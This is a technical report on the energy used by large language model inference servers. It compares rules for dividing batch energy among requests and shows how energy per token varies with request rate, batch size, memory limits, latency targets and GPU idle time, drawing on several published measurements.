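All of these benchmarks report averages, but a company that wants to bill customers for energy, or find out which of them use the most, must divide each batch's energy among its requests. Different rules for dividing it can give different results, even for two requests.

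In the earlier example, request A would use 100 joules alone, request B would use 60 alone, and the two together use 120. Suppose that A has a 100-token prompt and a 500-token answer, while B has a 950-token prompt and a 250-token answer.

| Rule | Request A | Request B | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 60 J | 60 J | Number of requests |
| By total tokens | 40 J | 80 J | Token counts |
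| By energy when run alone | 75 J | 45 J | A separate run of each request |
| Shapley value | 80 J | 40 J | A run of every possible group |

Equal shares are reasonable when the requests are alike. ML.ENERGY uses them for image generators, which start and finish a whole batch together. For A and B, dividing the energy by total tokens reverses the Shapley result, because each token in B's long prompt counts as much as each token in A's long answer. Counting only output tokens happens to match the Shapley values here, with 80 joules for A and 40 for B. But it would wrongly assign almost no energy to a request with a very long prompt and a one-word answer.

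Running A and B together saves 40 joules, and the Shapley value gives each request half of that saving. The number of possible groups roughly doubles with each extra request, so Luo and colleagues ran every group only for sets of eight requests in *JouleShare*. For sets of 16, they measured a sample of the possible orders.

They then compared the simpler rules with the Shapley value. When two requests shared the GPU, the token rule assigned about 14% of the energy to the wrong request on average. This error rose to roughly 22% for groups of six and then levelled off. It depended heavily on how different the requests were. For groups of eight that started together, it was 5% to 8% for ordinary chat, but up to 46% for artificial mixtures of very short and very long requests. Splitting the energy in proportion to what each request used when run alone misassigned only 8% to 10%, but no live service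 can run every request again on its own.

*JouleShare* offers a practical alternative, a small statistical model that learns from the measured Shapley values and predicts each request's share of the energy from its token counts. The model assigned 6% of the energy to the wrong requests when requests started together and 9% under continuous batching. Most of its improvement over the token rule comes from treating prompt and output tokens separately and from learning on measured shares. When Luo and colleagues fitted a separate weight for each kind of token using only the total energy of whole batches, the weights did barely better than the token rule.

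All these rules divide the same total, so the choice among them doesn't affect the footprint of the whole service, but the choice of what to include in the total does. Luo and colleagues subtract the GPU's idle power before dividing the energy, because the GPU would draw that power whichever requests it ran. This leaves out a modest amount of the electricity used on a busy server, but can leave out most of it on a quiet one. For live use, they propose dividing the energy of each short period among the requests active in it, but this leaves the energy of periods without requests unassigned. If the shares are to add up to all the energy used, the service needs another rule for idle energy, such as spreading it over all the day's requests.

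### Using a benchmark figure for a partly loaded server

In the previous section's 27-billion-parameter example, a server that receives one request a second uses 554 joules per answer. A benchmark that kept about 31 requests in the batch would report 120 joules, too low by a factor of 4.6. One that ran requests one at a time would report 2,700 joules, too high by a factor of 4.9. Yang and Armour warn that their full-load results may not hold at lighter loads.

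A full batch gives a better estimate when its size matches the number of requests usually in flight. In this example, about five requests share each step at one request a second, so a test with the maximum batch size set to five should come close to 554 joules. Operators can use ML.ENERGY's measurements at different batch sizes to make this estimate if they know how many requests are usually in flight and use the same model and hardware.

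Even the one-at-a-time figure is too low for a server that is idle most of the time. If the same server receives one request a minute, it is busy for about 5 seconds and idle for 55. At an idle power of 120 watts, it uses 6,600 joules between requests, in addition to the 2,700 needed for the answer. The total of 9,300 joules per request is more than three times the one-at-a-time figure.

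## How much does energy per request change with the request rate?

In published tests, a token takes about 3 to 70 times as much energy on a lightly loaded server as on a fully loaded one. The range is wide mainly because the light load varies between tests, from one request in progress to perhaps eight.

### One server at five request rates

Luo and colleagues measured the energy use of one server at different request rates. They ran Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, under vLLM on two NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs, splitting the work of each layer between the two. The prompts came from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They read the GPUs' energy counters ten times a second and the server's built-in sensor for total power once a second. The last column below is the output rate divided by the offered request rate.

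| Offered requests per second | GPU power | Server power | Output tokens per second | Server energy per token | Tokens per offered request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 662 W | 1,185 W | 401 | 2.955 J | 401 |
| 2 | 756 W | 1,265 W | 595 | 2.125 J | 298 |
| 4 | 792 W | 1,327 W | 1,158 | 1.147 J | 290 |
| 8 | 800 W | 1,354 W | 1,449 | 0.935 J | 181 |
| 16 | 802 W | 1,375 W | 1,494 | 0.920 J | 93 |

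Energy per token fell by a factor of 3.2 between 1 and 16 requests a second. Almost 90% of that reduction came by 4 requests a second, where GPU power had nearly levelled off. Raising the offered rate from 4 to 16 requests a second cut energy per token by only a further 20%.

The server was already sharing its work among several requests at the lightest load. A single request on this machine gets about 48 tokens a second, so an output of 401 tokens a second implies about eight requests in progress. (This estimate is rough. The paper puts the number of requests running in parallel at higher loads at up to about 20, which would give each one 75 tokens a second, faster than a request running alone. The serving test may have used different settings from the single-request test.)

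Luo and colleagues also gave the same server mathematics problems one at a time, and each token took about 29.7 joules. That is 10 times the figure at one request a second and 32 times the figure at 16. The comparison isn't exact, because the task was different and the answers were longer. Still, energy per token at 16 requests a second is lower by a factor of about 3 or 32, depending on whether the baseline is one request a second or one problem at a time.

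### Offered and completed requests

The last column of the table is the average length of an answer if the server keeps up with incoming requests. In that case it should stay roughly constant, because the prompts came from the same collection at every rate. But it drops from 290 tokens at 4 requests a second to 181 at 8 and 93 at 16, most likely because requests were arriving faster than the server could finish them. This is an inference, since the published table lists tokens but not completed requests.

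The earlier drop, from 401 to 298 tokens, must have another cause. The server's output nearly doubled between 2 and 4 requests a second, so it had spare capacity at 2. Perhaps the prompts in the test with the lowest request rate happened to require longer answers.

If answers still averaged 290 tokens at the two highest rates, the server finished about 5 requests a second in both tests. At an offered rate of 16 requests a second, dividing the server's 1,375 watts by the completed rate gives about 267 joules per request, while dividing by the offered rate gives 86. The lower figure includes all 16 requests sent each second, although the server answered only about 5 of them and left the other 11 in the queue. If users sent 32 requests a second, dividing by the offered rate would halve the energy per request, even though the server would be doing no more work.

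However, a completed rate below the offered rate doesn't prove that a server is overloaded. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which an 8-billion-parameter model under vLLM received 200 requests at random times. At average offered rates of 4, 16 and 64 requests a second, it completed 3.77, 12.79 and 31.46 a second. At the highest rate, the requests took only about 3 seconds to send, but the completed rate is averaged over the whole test of about 6 seconds, including the time spent finishing requests after the last one arrived.

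Each of the three tests lasted about 3 seconds longer than the expected sending time, probably because the server needed that time to finish the last answers. The median wait for the first token rose only from 67 to 84 milliseconds, so there can't have been much of a queue. A longer test would have made the final 3 seconds negligible.

Luo and colleagues found a different pattern. When they doubled the offered rate from 8 to 16, output rose by only 3%, and a few seconds at the end of a test are unlikely to explain so small an increase. Whatever causes the offered and completed rates to differ, the completed rate is the right one to divide by, measured over a period long enough that the start and end don't matter.

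### From a mostly idle GPU to a busy one

*LLM-PowerTrace* tested three Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, starting from a much lighter load. Requests arrived at random times, at average rates from 0.25 to 8 a second. The models ran under vLLM on H200 GPUs, two for the largest model and one for each of the others. The meter covered only the GPUs.

Averaged over the three models, energy per request fell from 1,900 joules at the lowest rate to 109 at the highest, a 17-fold drop. Energy per token fell by about the same factor, from 4.9 to 0.28 joules, because the average answer was about 390 tokens long at both rates. A request took 3.1 seconds at the lowest rate and 4.1 at the highest, so the servers were still keeping up at 8 requests a second.

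By Little's law, about 0.8 requests were in flight on average at the lowest rate and 33 at the highest. With random arrivals, an average of 0.8 means the GPU was idle almost half the time. An H200 with a model loaded draws about 121 watts when idle, which accounts for very roughly 300 of the 1,900 joules per request. Most of the remaining energy went into running the model for only one or two requests at a time. So even at one request every four seconds, small batches wasted more energy than idle time did.

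### Tests with a fixed number of requests

Other experiments control the number of simultaneous requests rather than the request rate, so they measure the effect of sharing but not of idle time.

The largest such test is also in *LLM-PowerTrace*. The researchers ran six models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on three types of GPU and kept between 1 and 256 requests in flight for 20 minutes at a time. The prompts were short, with a median of 212 tokens, and answers had at most 512. On average, GPU energy per token fell 45-fold, from 3.9 joules with one request to 0.088 with 256. The reduction ranged from 17-fold to 72-fold across the 18 combinations of model and GPU. This spread is unlikely to be measurement noise, because energy per token varied by less than 1% across three runs of one configuration.

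Part of that saving came with slower responses. The average request took 5 to 6 seconds with up to 32 requests in flight, but 21 seconds with 256. A service with a strict latency limit would have to stay well below the number of concurrent requests that gives the lowest energy per request.

Pronk and Zhao (2025), in *Benchmarking Energy Efficiency of Large Language Models Using vLLM*, looked for the point at which the saving runs out. They used a desktop computer with two RTX 3090s, GPUs sold mainly for gaming. They tested seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and three other models with about 3 billion. In each test, they sent vLLM between 5 and 5,000 unfinished sentences at once for the model to complete.

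GPU energy per request fell as the number of requests sent together grew, then levelled off at about 100 requests, or about 40 for the largest Pythia model. These counts are not request rates or batch sizes. Once the batch is full, adding more requests lengthens the test but hardly changes the energy each one uses.

The values at the smallest loads are less certain than the plateau, because the measuring software recorded power only every 15 seconds and a small model can probably complete five sentences in much less time. The load at which the plateau starts is also specific to these small models, short prompts and consumer GPUs. In the *LLM-PowerTrace* test, the average time per request rose sharply somewhere above 32 requests, which suggests that the energy saving was slowing there too, but the exact point depends on the model and GPU.

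In the Oxford comparison, Yang and Armour reran the requests from two of their full-load tests, a mathematics competition and a set of programming problems, one at a time on a machine with eight H100 GPUs. The seven configurations were three mixture-of-experts models, each with reasoning on and off, and a dense model with 70 billion parameters. After a warm-up, they measured the GPUs' energy use for 256 seconds per configuration.

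Running one request at a time cut throughput 11-fold but GPU power only 1.5-fold, so energy per token rose by the factor of 6.6 reported earlier. For a single request, the eight GPUs together still drew 1.7 to 1.9 kilowatts with the mixture-of-experts models and 3.2 kilowatts with the dense model. Energy per token ranged from 9.8 joules for a model that uses 12 billion parameters per token to 33 joules for the dense model. Yang and Armour warn against treating 6.6 as a universal penalty for small batches, because they tested only seven configurations on one machine.

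Bernhard and Yardimci (2026), in *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time*, took similar measurements because they wanted to send requests wherever electricity was causing the least carbon dioxide emissions. They work at Solyx AI, which makes software for directing requests to different data centres. To estimate the energy involved, they measured GPU power at increasing numbers of simultaneous requests, using Llama 3.1 8B under vLLM.

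On an H100, energy per token fell from 3.37 joules at "low" load to 0.104 at saturation, a factor of 32. On an A100, it fell from 3.51 to 0.123, a factor of 28.5. The paper doesn't give the number of requests at low load, but for a model of this size, the decode-step equation gives about 2.6 joules per token for a single request when memory runs at full speed. The low load was therefore probably one request at a time, or close to it.

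Bernhard and Yardimci point out that this difference can outweigh the benefit of cleaner electricity. A nearly empty server on a clean grid can cause more emissions per token than a full one on a dirtier grid.

### The hundredfold saving

Delavande and colleagues report the largest reduction in energy per request, a factor of 100, and attribute much of it to the timing of requests. They compared three setups, all running Llama 3.1 8B on one H100.

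| Set-up | Energy per request | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers library, one request after another | 0.12 Wh (432 J) | – |
| Serving engine with continuous batching, random delays | 0.0096 Wh (35 J) | 12.5-fold |
| Same engine, one request every 500 milliseconds | 0.0011 Wh (4 J) | 8.7-fold |

The first reduction comes from switching from the Transformers library, a general toolkit for running models, to Hugging Face's serving engine, Text Generation Inference, which batches requests and combines many small GPU operations into fewer large ones. The number format may also have changed, because the paper describes the baseline as using two bytes per parameter in one place and four in another. In the researchers' tests, switching from four bytes to a smaller format cut the energy of prefill by up to a factor of four. The 12.5-fold reduction therefore reflects the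 difference between two ways of running a model and doesn't isolate the effect of load.

The second reduction has a more serious problem. The same paper gives the H100's idle power as about 120 watts. If a request arrives every half second, the GPU uses at least

$$120\ \text{W} \times 0.5\ \text{s} = 60\ \text{J}$$

per request, even if it does nothing at all. The reported 4 joules is one-fifteenth of that. To use so little, the GPU would have to draw an average of 8 watts. The idle power is not an unusual reading, either. *LLM-PowerTrace* reports 126 watts for most of its H100s with a model loaded, and 78 watts for the lowest one. Even at 78 watts, the GPU would use 39 joules in half a second.

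Four joules also seems too little for the work itself. The prompts averaged about 1,200 tokens. Reading one takes about 19 trillion operations, or 0.02 seconds at the H100's full speed. At the power GPUs usually draw during prefill, reading the prompt uses about 11 joules, before the model produces any of its answer. The 4-joule figure therefore can't include all the energy the GPU used during the test. Some energy may be missing from the total, or the division may be wrong.

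If the average request rate stays the same, a different arrival pattern can change the energy per request only by changing the average power. An H100 draws about 120 watts when idle and 700 at its limit, so timing alone can change the energy per request less than sixfold. An 8.7-fold reduction would also require a change in the request rate.

The 35-joule figure for random delays may be correct, but only if requests arrived less than 0.29 seconds apart on average, because idling alone would use 35 joules in that time. Regular arrivals could still save some energy, for example by avoiding bursts that slow the server down, but we can't tell how much from these measurements.

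### Why the ratios differ

The table compares the experiments that report a usable ratio between two loads.

| Experiment | Models and GPUs | Loads compared | Energy metered | Fall in energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 27 billion parameters, two RTX PRO 6000s | 1 and 16 offered requests a second | Whole server | 3.2-fold |
| Yang and Armour | Seven configurations, eight H100s | One in flight and full load | GPUs | 6.6-fold (2.9 to 18.5) |
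| *LLM-PowerTrace*, random arrivals | 8 to 32 billion parameters, H200s | 0.25 and 8 requests a second | GPUs | 17-fold |
| Bernhard and Yardimci | 8 billion parameters, H100 and A100 | "Low" and saturated | GPU | 32-fold and 28.5-fold |
| *LLM-PowerTrace*, fixed number in flight | 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, A100, H100 and H200 | 1 and 256 in flight | GPU | 45-fold (17 to 72) |

Much of the difference comes from the starting load. Energy per token falls fastest when the first few requests begin to share a batch, so a test that starts with about eight requests misses most of the drop. This is why Luo and colleagues found a small ratio when they varied the request rate and a large one when they compared a full server with a single request. Stopping a test at 33 requests in flight also usually gives a smaller ratio than continuing to 256.

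Request length also changes the ratio. Long prompts leave less work for the requests in a batch to share, and long answers limit how many requests fit in a full batch. Yang and Armour's test questions led to long answers, which probably helps explain why their average ratio is well below 30.

The load that a given request rate puts on a GPU also depends on the length of the requests. *LLM-PowerTrace* reports that, with 32 requests in flight on one H200, a request took 1.7 seconds when the prompt and answer had 128 tokens each, and 35 seconds when both had 2,048. By Little's law, the GPU was completing about 19 short requests a second, or 0.9 long ones. One request a second would therefore leave the GPU mostly idle if the requests were short, but would be slightly more than it could handle at this batch size if they were long. Two services with the same request rate can thus be at opposite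 ends of the energy curve.

How much power rises with load depends on the model and the GPU. When a 32-billion-parameter model ran on one A100, power rose from about 350 to 400 watts as the number of requests went from 1 to 256. The GPU was near its 400-watt limit even with a single request, so energy per token fell almost as fast as throughput rose. Batching saves less energy per token on a GPU that draws much less power for one request than for a full batch, because the increase in power offsets part of the gain in throughput.

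The saving from larger batches is harder to predict for mixture-of-experts models. A larger batch needs more experts, which reduces the saving. But Vellaisamy and colleagues found that sending tokens to separate experts adds a large fixed energy overhead at low load, and a larger batch spreads that overhead over more tokens. Six of the seven Oxford configurations were mixture-of-experts models, so their ratios reflect both effects.

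In the test by Luo and colleagues, energy per token fell by nearly the same factor whether the measurement covered the whole server (3.2-fold) or only the GPUs (3.1-fold, from 1.65 to 0.54 joules). The rest of the server accounted for over 40% of the power and drew about the same amount at every request rate. The choice of what to measure would probably matter more on a nearly idle server. The GPUs' power drops sharply between requests, while the processors and fans may keep drawing several hundred watts, so measuring only the GPUs would miss a growing share of the energy per request as the rate fell.

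## What happens to energy when the batch is full?

Energy per request falls as more requests share each step. It stops falling once the batch can't grow, and under some conditions it then rises. People call a server saturated when it has reached any of four limits, and each limit has a different effect on the next request.

| Limit | What one more request does | Energy per completed request |
|---|---|---|
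| Engine's cap on requests running together | Waits in the queue | Stays level |
| KV-cache memory | Waits for room, or displaces a running request | Stays level, or rises if the engine has to repeat work |
| Computing capacity | Joins the batch and slows every request in it | Stays roughly level |
| Latency limit | Joins the batch and makes some answers late | May still fall, unless late answers don't count |

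### The engine's cap and computing capacity

The cap is a setting in the serving software. In the Oxford tests, Yang and Armour kept vLLM's defaults of 256 requests on three machines and up to 1,024 on the other three. If a server reaches its cap with memory and computing capacity to spare, the operator can reduce the energy per request by raising the cap.

Computing capacity physically limits the gains from larger batches. When Chung and colleagues increased the batch size for Qwen 3 Coder, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, on one B200 GPU, the gains had nearly run out at about 512 requests. Beyond such a point, a larger batch barely changes energy per token, but each user's text arrives more slowly.

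DeepSeek R1, a much larger model running on eight B200s, ran out of memory before it used all of the server's arithmetic capacity. Its throughput was still rising linearly at the largest batch that fit, so a larger batch would have cut energy per token further.

More memory can therefore save energy even if it requires another GPU. The weights of GPT-OSS 120B take about 61 GiB (a GiB is 1,024³ bytes, slightly more than a gigabyte). On one 80-gigabyte H100, Chung and colleagues could run at most 64 requests together. Two H100s could run 2,048, and their lowest energy per token was 68% below the single GPU's. One B200, which has 180 gigabytes, could already run 3,072 requests, so a second one only added communication overhead.

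### How many requests fit in memory

For most models, the memory that the KV cache needs per token follows from the model's published dimensions. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Making Preemption Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving*, give the formula as

$$\text{bytes per token} = 2 \times L \times H \times d \times b$$

$L$ is the number of layers, $H$ is the number of key-value heads in each layer, $d$ is the length of the vectors that each head stores, and $b$ is the number of bytes used to store each number in those vectors. The factor of 2 is there because each head stores both a key vector and a value vector. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads per layer, with vectors of length 128 and two bytes per number, so each token takes 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB.

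Yang and Armour ran this model on an RTX 5090, a desktop GPU with 32 gigabytes of memory, and let vLLM use 95% of that memory, or about 30.4 GiB. The weights take 15.0 GiB, which leaves 15.4 GiB for the cache, enough for about 126,000 tokens.

| Tokens per request, prompt and answer | Cache per request | Requests that fit in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 31 MiB | 504 (but the engine's cap is 256) |
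| 2,000 | 250 MiB | 63 |
| 8,000 | 1.0 GiB | 15 |
| 32,000 | 3.9 GiB | 3 |

On this machine, the cap is the tighter limit for requests shorter than about 490 tokens, and memory is the tighter limit for longer ones. The limit the server reaches first can therefore change from day to day, depending on the length of its users' requests.

These counts are slightly too high because the engine also uses working memory. The cache size that the engine reports when it starts is a safer figure. For a 14-billion-parameter model on one H100, *Inference for Reasoning Models* gives this figure as 245,088 tokens, enough for 119 requests of 2,048 tokens or 7 of 32,768.

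A model's size is a poor guide to the size of its cache. DeepSeek R1 is many times larger than Llama 3.1 8B but needs only 69 KiB of cache per token, because it stores keys and values in compressed form.

When the cache is full, the energy used per token depends on the length of the requests. In each decode step, the GPU reads the weights and the caches of all running requests. The RTX 5090 can fit at most 63 requests of 2,000 tokens or three requests of 32,000 tokens. With the 63 shorter requests, it reads about 30 GiB per step and generates 63 tokens, or 0.5 GiB per token. With the three longer requests, it reads about 27 GiB and generates three tokens, or 9 GiB per token. The steps take similar amounts of time and energy, so each token of the longer requests uses nearly 20 times as much energy.

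### Why late tokens use more energy

The same effect appears in long answers. Yang and Armour found that energy per token rose 2.0- to 4.9-fold between roughly the first 8,000 output tokens and the last 8,000, with output limits of up to 128,000 tokens.

Energy per token increased because throughput fell more than GPU power did. In the server logs, the number of running requests fell to 19–37% of its initial level and throughput fell to 19–46%, while GPU power stayed at 78–94%. A GPU that draws 94% of its initial power at 19% of its initial throughput uses 4.9 times as much energy per token.

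The cache stayed nearly full, which suggests that the batch shrank mainly because the remaining requests grew, not because the test was running out of questions. If so, a busy live service would have the same problem, since new requests can't join when there is no room for their caches.

Reasoning tasks are the most affected. Across the models that Chung and colleagues tested on B200s, answers to hard problems averaged 6,988 tokens, compared with 717 in ordinary conversation. They took 25 times as much energy to generate (4,625 joules against 184).

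For Qwen 3 32B, the measurements also separate the two causes of the doubling in energy per token reported earlier. With 128 requests in the batch, a token took 0.209 joules in conversation and 0.312 joules in reasoning. Longer requests alone therefore raised the energy per token 1.5-fold. The remaining factor of 1.4 comes from the larger batches that conversation allows.

### Long prompts and long answers

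Long prompts reduce the energy saved by batching even before they fill the memory, because batching does little to make prefill more efficient. Vellaisamy and colleagues found this for both the smaller model discussed earlier and Llama 3.1 8B on an H200. For the Llama model with 10-token answers, a single request used 3.85 times as much energy per token as a batch of 16 when prompts had 512 tokens, but only 1.47 times as much when they had 2,048.

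At 4,096 tokens, the batch of 16 ran out of memory. The caches would have needed only about 8 GiB of the GPU's 141 gigabytes, so temporary results probably took up most of the rest. The researchers used the general-purpose Transformers library, which uses memory much less efficiently than a serving engine.

Lengthening a short answer can lower energy per token while raising energy per request, as in the earlier example with 10 and 512 output tokens. With much longer answers, both measures rise. For Llama 3.1 8B with 512-token prompts and a batch of 16, increasing the output from 128 to 8,192 tokens raised energy per token from 0.55 to 2.36 joules. Energy per request rose from 70 to about 19,300 joules, a 275-fold increase for 64 times as many output tokens.

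The growing cache explains only part of this increase. By the formula above, the average data read per step should have risen by about half, but energy per token rose more than fourfold. Much of the difference is probably due to the Transformers library, which handles long caches inefficiently. Energy per token should also rise with vLLM, but the size of the increase may differ.

### When the engine has to repeat work

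A KV cache grows with every token, so requests that fit in memory when they started may not fit later. According to vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning*, when the engine runs out of cache space, it preempts a running request by discarding its cache, then recomputes the cache once there is space. The GPU therefore uses energy to process the same tokens again.

Shi and colleagues replayed 399 olympiad-level mathematics problems, with a median answer of 17,089 tokens, on H200 GPUs. Under vLLM and two other existing systems, 21% to 23% of the requests stalled for over a minute. The researchers' system, Stint, copies the cache to the host computer's memory and guarantees each returning request a turn to generate new tokens. Stint finished the same work 10.7% sooner than recomputation did. The researchers didn't measure energy, but if power was about the same, energy per request also fell by about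 a tenth.

The loss can be much larger when users send a series of related requests, as in a long conversation or a program that calls the model repeatedly. Engines often keep the cache of a finished request so that they don't have to reprocess the same text when the next request begins with it (prefix caching). When memory is short, the engine deletes these caches, and the next request in each series needs a full prefill. That delays the other series, whose saved caches are then more likely to be deleted before they are needed.

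*Serving Agentic Robot Fleets* (2026) measured throughput on a vLLM server that controlled robots. With 20 robots, the server processed about 0.7 million prompt tokens and generated about 27,000 output tokens a minute. With 32, it processed about 1.5 million prompt tokens a minute but generated only about 4,000 output tokens. The study gives no energy figures for this comparison, but if power stayed the same, each output token took nearly seven times as much energy with 32 robots as with 20.

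*Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) found that the use of the GPU's arithmetic units can keep rising beyond saturation, because the GPU is recomputing deleted caches. An operator who watches only this measure might wrongly conclude that the server is becoming more efficient.

A short surge can also start this cycle, which may continue after the surge ends. In tests with one group of GPUs for prefill and three for decode, *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (2026) found that a surge of 300% could trap the server in this cycle at 46% to 70% of the load that would overload it under steady traffic. An operator who expects such surges therefore has a reason to stay well below the load with the lowest energy per request.

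### Waiting times near saturation

Waiting times rise steeply before a server is completely full, because requests arrive irregularly. In the simplest queueing model, which has one server and random arrivals, the average wait is

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times S$$

where $S$ is the average time needed to serve a request and $\rho$ is the load as a fraction of capacity. At 90% of capacity the average wait is 9 times the service time, and at 99% it is 99 times. A language model server has shorter waits at the same load because it runs many requests together, but its waits also rise steeply close to capacity.

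Raising the load from 90% to 99% of capacity spreads the server's fixed power over 10% more requests, which cuts energy per request by at most 9%. In the simple model, the same increase in load makes the average wait 11 times as long.

In the earlier 27-billion-parameter example, if the engine can use 95% of an 80-gigabyte H100, 22 gigabytes remain after the weights, enough for 44 requests with half a gigabyte of cache each. With all 44 running, the GPU completes about 6.5 requests a second at 96 joules each, compared with 120 joules at 5 requests a second. If requests arrive faster than that, the energy per completed request stays at 96 joules while the queue keeps growing.

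An operator who measures only how fast tokens arrive after the first one can easily miss such delays. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports tests in which two models received 16 requests a second. The 8-billion-parameter model took about 0.1 seconds or less to produce its first token. The 32-billion-parameter model took 4.5 to 9.8 seconds, depending on a scheduling setting, but then produced a token every 41 milliseconds, which is faster than most people read. Most of the delay probably came from waiting in the queue.

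Above capacity, the average latency depends on how long the test lasts. *Callo* (2026) ran vLLM at 0.045 sessions a second, slightly above the 0.04 that its main set-up could handle. At the end of the run, 90 of the 754 measured requests had not been sent because earlier requests in their sessions were unfinished. The queue was still growing, so a longer run would have given a higher average latency.

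### Counting only requests that meet the latency limit

*BIRDS* (Shi and Ding, 2026), a study of the harm that language model serving does to ecosystems, uses a stricter definition of full load. It reports most of its results at the maximum sustainable throughput, the highest request rate at which the server is stable and meets its latency limits. More than 95% of the harm it calculates comes from electricity use.

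To find this rate, they sent requests to vLLM at increasing rates. At each rate, they let the server warm up for 60 seconds and measured it for 180, usually three times. They discarded any rate at which the queue kept growing or the server exceeded its latency limits. For chat with models of 7 billion parameters or more, 90% of requests had to receive their first token within one second, and 90% had to average no more than 150 milliseconds per token after that. For models below 3 billion parameters, these limits were 250 and 50 milliseconds.

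Energy per request here is average power divided by the number of requests per second that the server completes within the time limits. Late answers use energy but don't count as completed requests.

This can change which load looks most efficient. Suppose a server draws 1,200 watts at 10 requests a second and answers 95% of them in time. At 12 requests a second, it draws 1,250 watts and answers only 60% in time.

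| Requests completed per second | Answered in time | Energy per completed request | Energy per request answered in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 120 J | 126 J |
| 12 | 60% | 104 J | 174 J |

The higher load looks better only if late answers are counted. Sisodia (2026), in *Toward Sustainable Distributed LLM Inference*, proposes a similar measure, the number of requests per joule answered within the time limits. Leaving out late answers is a convention, since they may still have some value to users. This convention suits live chat better than overnight jobs, for which the lowest-energy load is usually also the best.

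In a test with Gemma 4 models, Shi and Ding found that the environmental impact per request fell quickly as traffic increased, then flattened near saturation, where delays began to rise. A service can therefore meet its latency limits and still get most of the energy saving, though stricter limits may reduce the saving by ruling out the large batches that use the least energy.

The latency limit can change which hardware uses less energy. For a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model, Chung and colleagues compared GPU configurations that kept the median gap between tokens to 50 milliseconds or less. Two H100s could run 128 requests together within that limit, while a single B200, the newer GPU, could run only 64. The H100s used 53% less energy per token. With looser limits, the B200 could run larger batches and usually used less energy per token than the H100s. An energy figure at maximum sustainable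 throughput is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the latency limits.

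## Why does a figure taken at peak throughput misjudge a real deployment?

A benchmark run at full load measures a server's energy per request in its busiest hour. Most services also have quiet hours, when they can't easily switch off the machines they need only at the peak. Multiplying the peak figure by a year's requests therefore underestimates the year's electricity use. The size of the gap depends mainly on how uneven demand is and how much power idle servers draw.

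### Capacity for the busiest hour

Suppose a service receives 20 requests a second at its busiest and 6 on average. It needs enough servers for 20, so on average it uses at most 30% of its capacity. It also needs some spare servers, because machines fail and waiting times rise steeply near full capacity. *inference-fleet-sim* (2026), which describes a program for planning groups of GPUs, found in simulations that a group with only 30% of its capacity in use can still exceed its limit on the wait for the first token.

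Demand varies over seconds as well as hours. *DualScale* (2026) examined a week of language model requests on Microsoft's Azure cloud and found bursts at every timescale. The request rate still varied strongly when averaged over periods of up to 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours.

Combining the traffic of many users smooths out short bursts. If requests arrive independently at an average of one a second, a ten-second period typically brings 10, give or take 3. At 100 a second, it brings 1,000, give or take 32. But combining traffic doesn't remove the difference between day and night unless the users live in different time zones.

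Servers typically ran well below peak load even before language models. In *The Case for Energy-Proportional Computing* (2007), Google engineers Barroso and Hölzle plotted the processor use of more than 5,000 servers over six months. The servers were rarely idle or close to full load, and spent most of their time at 10% to 50% of their maximum utilisation. Barroso and Hölzle argued that operators need this spare capacity, because a service that runs close to 100% on average can't absorb a small surge or a fault, and even routine maintenance becomes risky. Large services also spread their data over many machines, so they have to keep all of them available when demand is low.

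Even an energy-efficient server of that time drew about half its maximum power while doing almost nothing. If power rises linearly from there, a server at 25% load draws 62.5% of its maximum power, so each unit of work takes 2.5 times as much energy as at full load. Barroso and Hölzle called for energy-proportional machines, which would draw almost no power when idle and more as load increased. They also urged developers of energy benchmarks to report results below peak load.

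At partial load, the server that Luo and colleagues tested draws power even less in proportion to its output than the 2007 server. At one request a second, it produced 27% of its highest output but drew 86% of its highest power. The straight line for the 2007 server gives 63% of highest power at that share of output.

A quieter server also uses energy between requests, when its GPUs idle at lower power. The request-rate tests in the earlier sections mostly measured the effect of small batches. Researchers need records of real use to find out how much energy goes to idling.

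### GPUs that wait with a model loaded

For *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026), Lei, Fernandez and colleagues recorded the power and activity of 756 GPUs at a university every second for 31 days. The cluster had six types of NVIDIA GPU, including the H100 and B200, and its users' work ranged from training to live services.

The researchers sorted each GPU's time into three states. In active execution, a program is loaded and working. In deep idle, no program is loaded and power is at its lowest. In execution-idle, a program is loaded, but the arithmetic units and memory are less than 5% active and data moves to or from the GPU at less than 1 gigabyte a second. They counted only periods of at least five seconds.

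During one job, an L40S, a mid-range data-centre GPU, drew about 110 watts in execution-idle and 35 watts in deep idle. In a separate test, Lei and colleagues left a loaded program idle for 2,048 seconds (about 34 minutes), and the GPU's power was still raised at the end.

With deep idle excluded, jobs that lasted at least two hours spent nearly a fifth of their time and 10.7% of their energy in execution-idle. Training jobs and jobs that processed a fixed set of inputs spent only 6% to 7% of their energy in that state. Online serving jobs spent 61% of their time and 48% of their energy there, because their users kept models loaded for requests that came irregularly.

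If GPUs use 48% of their energy while idle, counting that energy multiplies the energy per request by 1/(1 − 0.48), or about 1.9. The difference from a peak figure is probably larger, because GPUs that are idle so often are unlikely to run full batches when they are working.

A university cluster may be quieter than a commercial service, so Lei and colleagues also replayed public records of requests derived from OpenAI, Azure and Qwen services. The last column below shows how much energy per request rises when waiting time is included.

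| Replayed trace | Time in execution-idle | Energy in execution-idle | Increase in energy per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Code | 76% | 65% | 2.9-fold |
| BurstGPT Chat (OpenAI) | 72% | 52% | 2.1-fold |
| Azure Chat | 29% | 17% | 1.2-fold |
| Qwen Reason | 18% | 8% | 1.1-fold |
| Qwen Chat | 14% | 7% | 1.1-fold |

Part of the spread comes from differences in request length. The median gap between requests to the same GPU was about 4 to 8 seconds in every trace. A long reasoning answer can keep the GPU busy for that whole time, while a short coding request leaves it idle again almost immediately.

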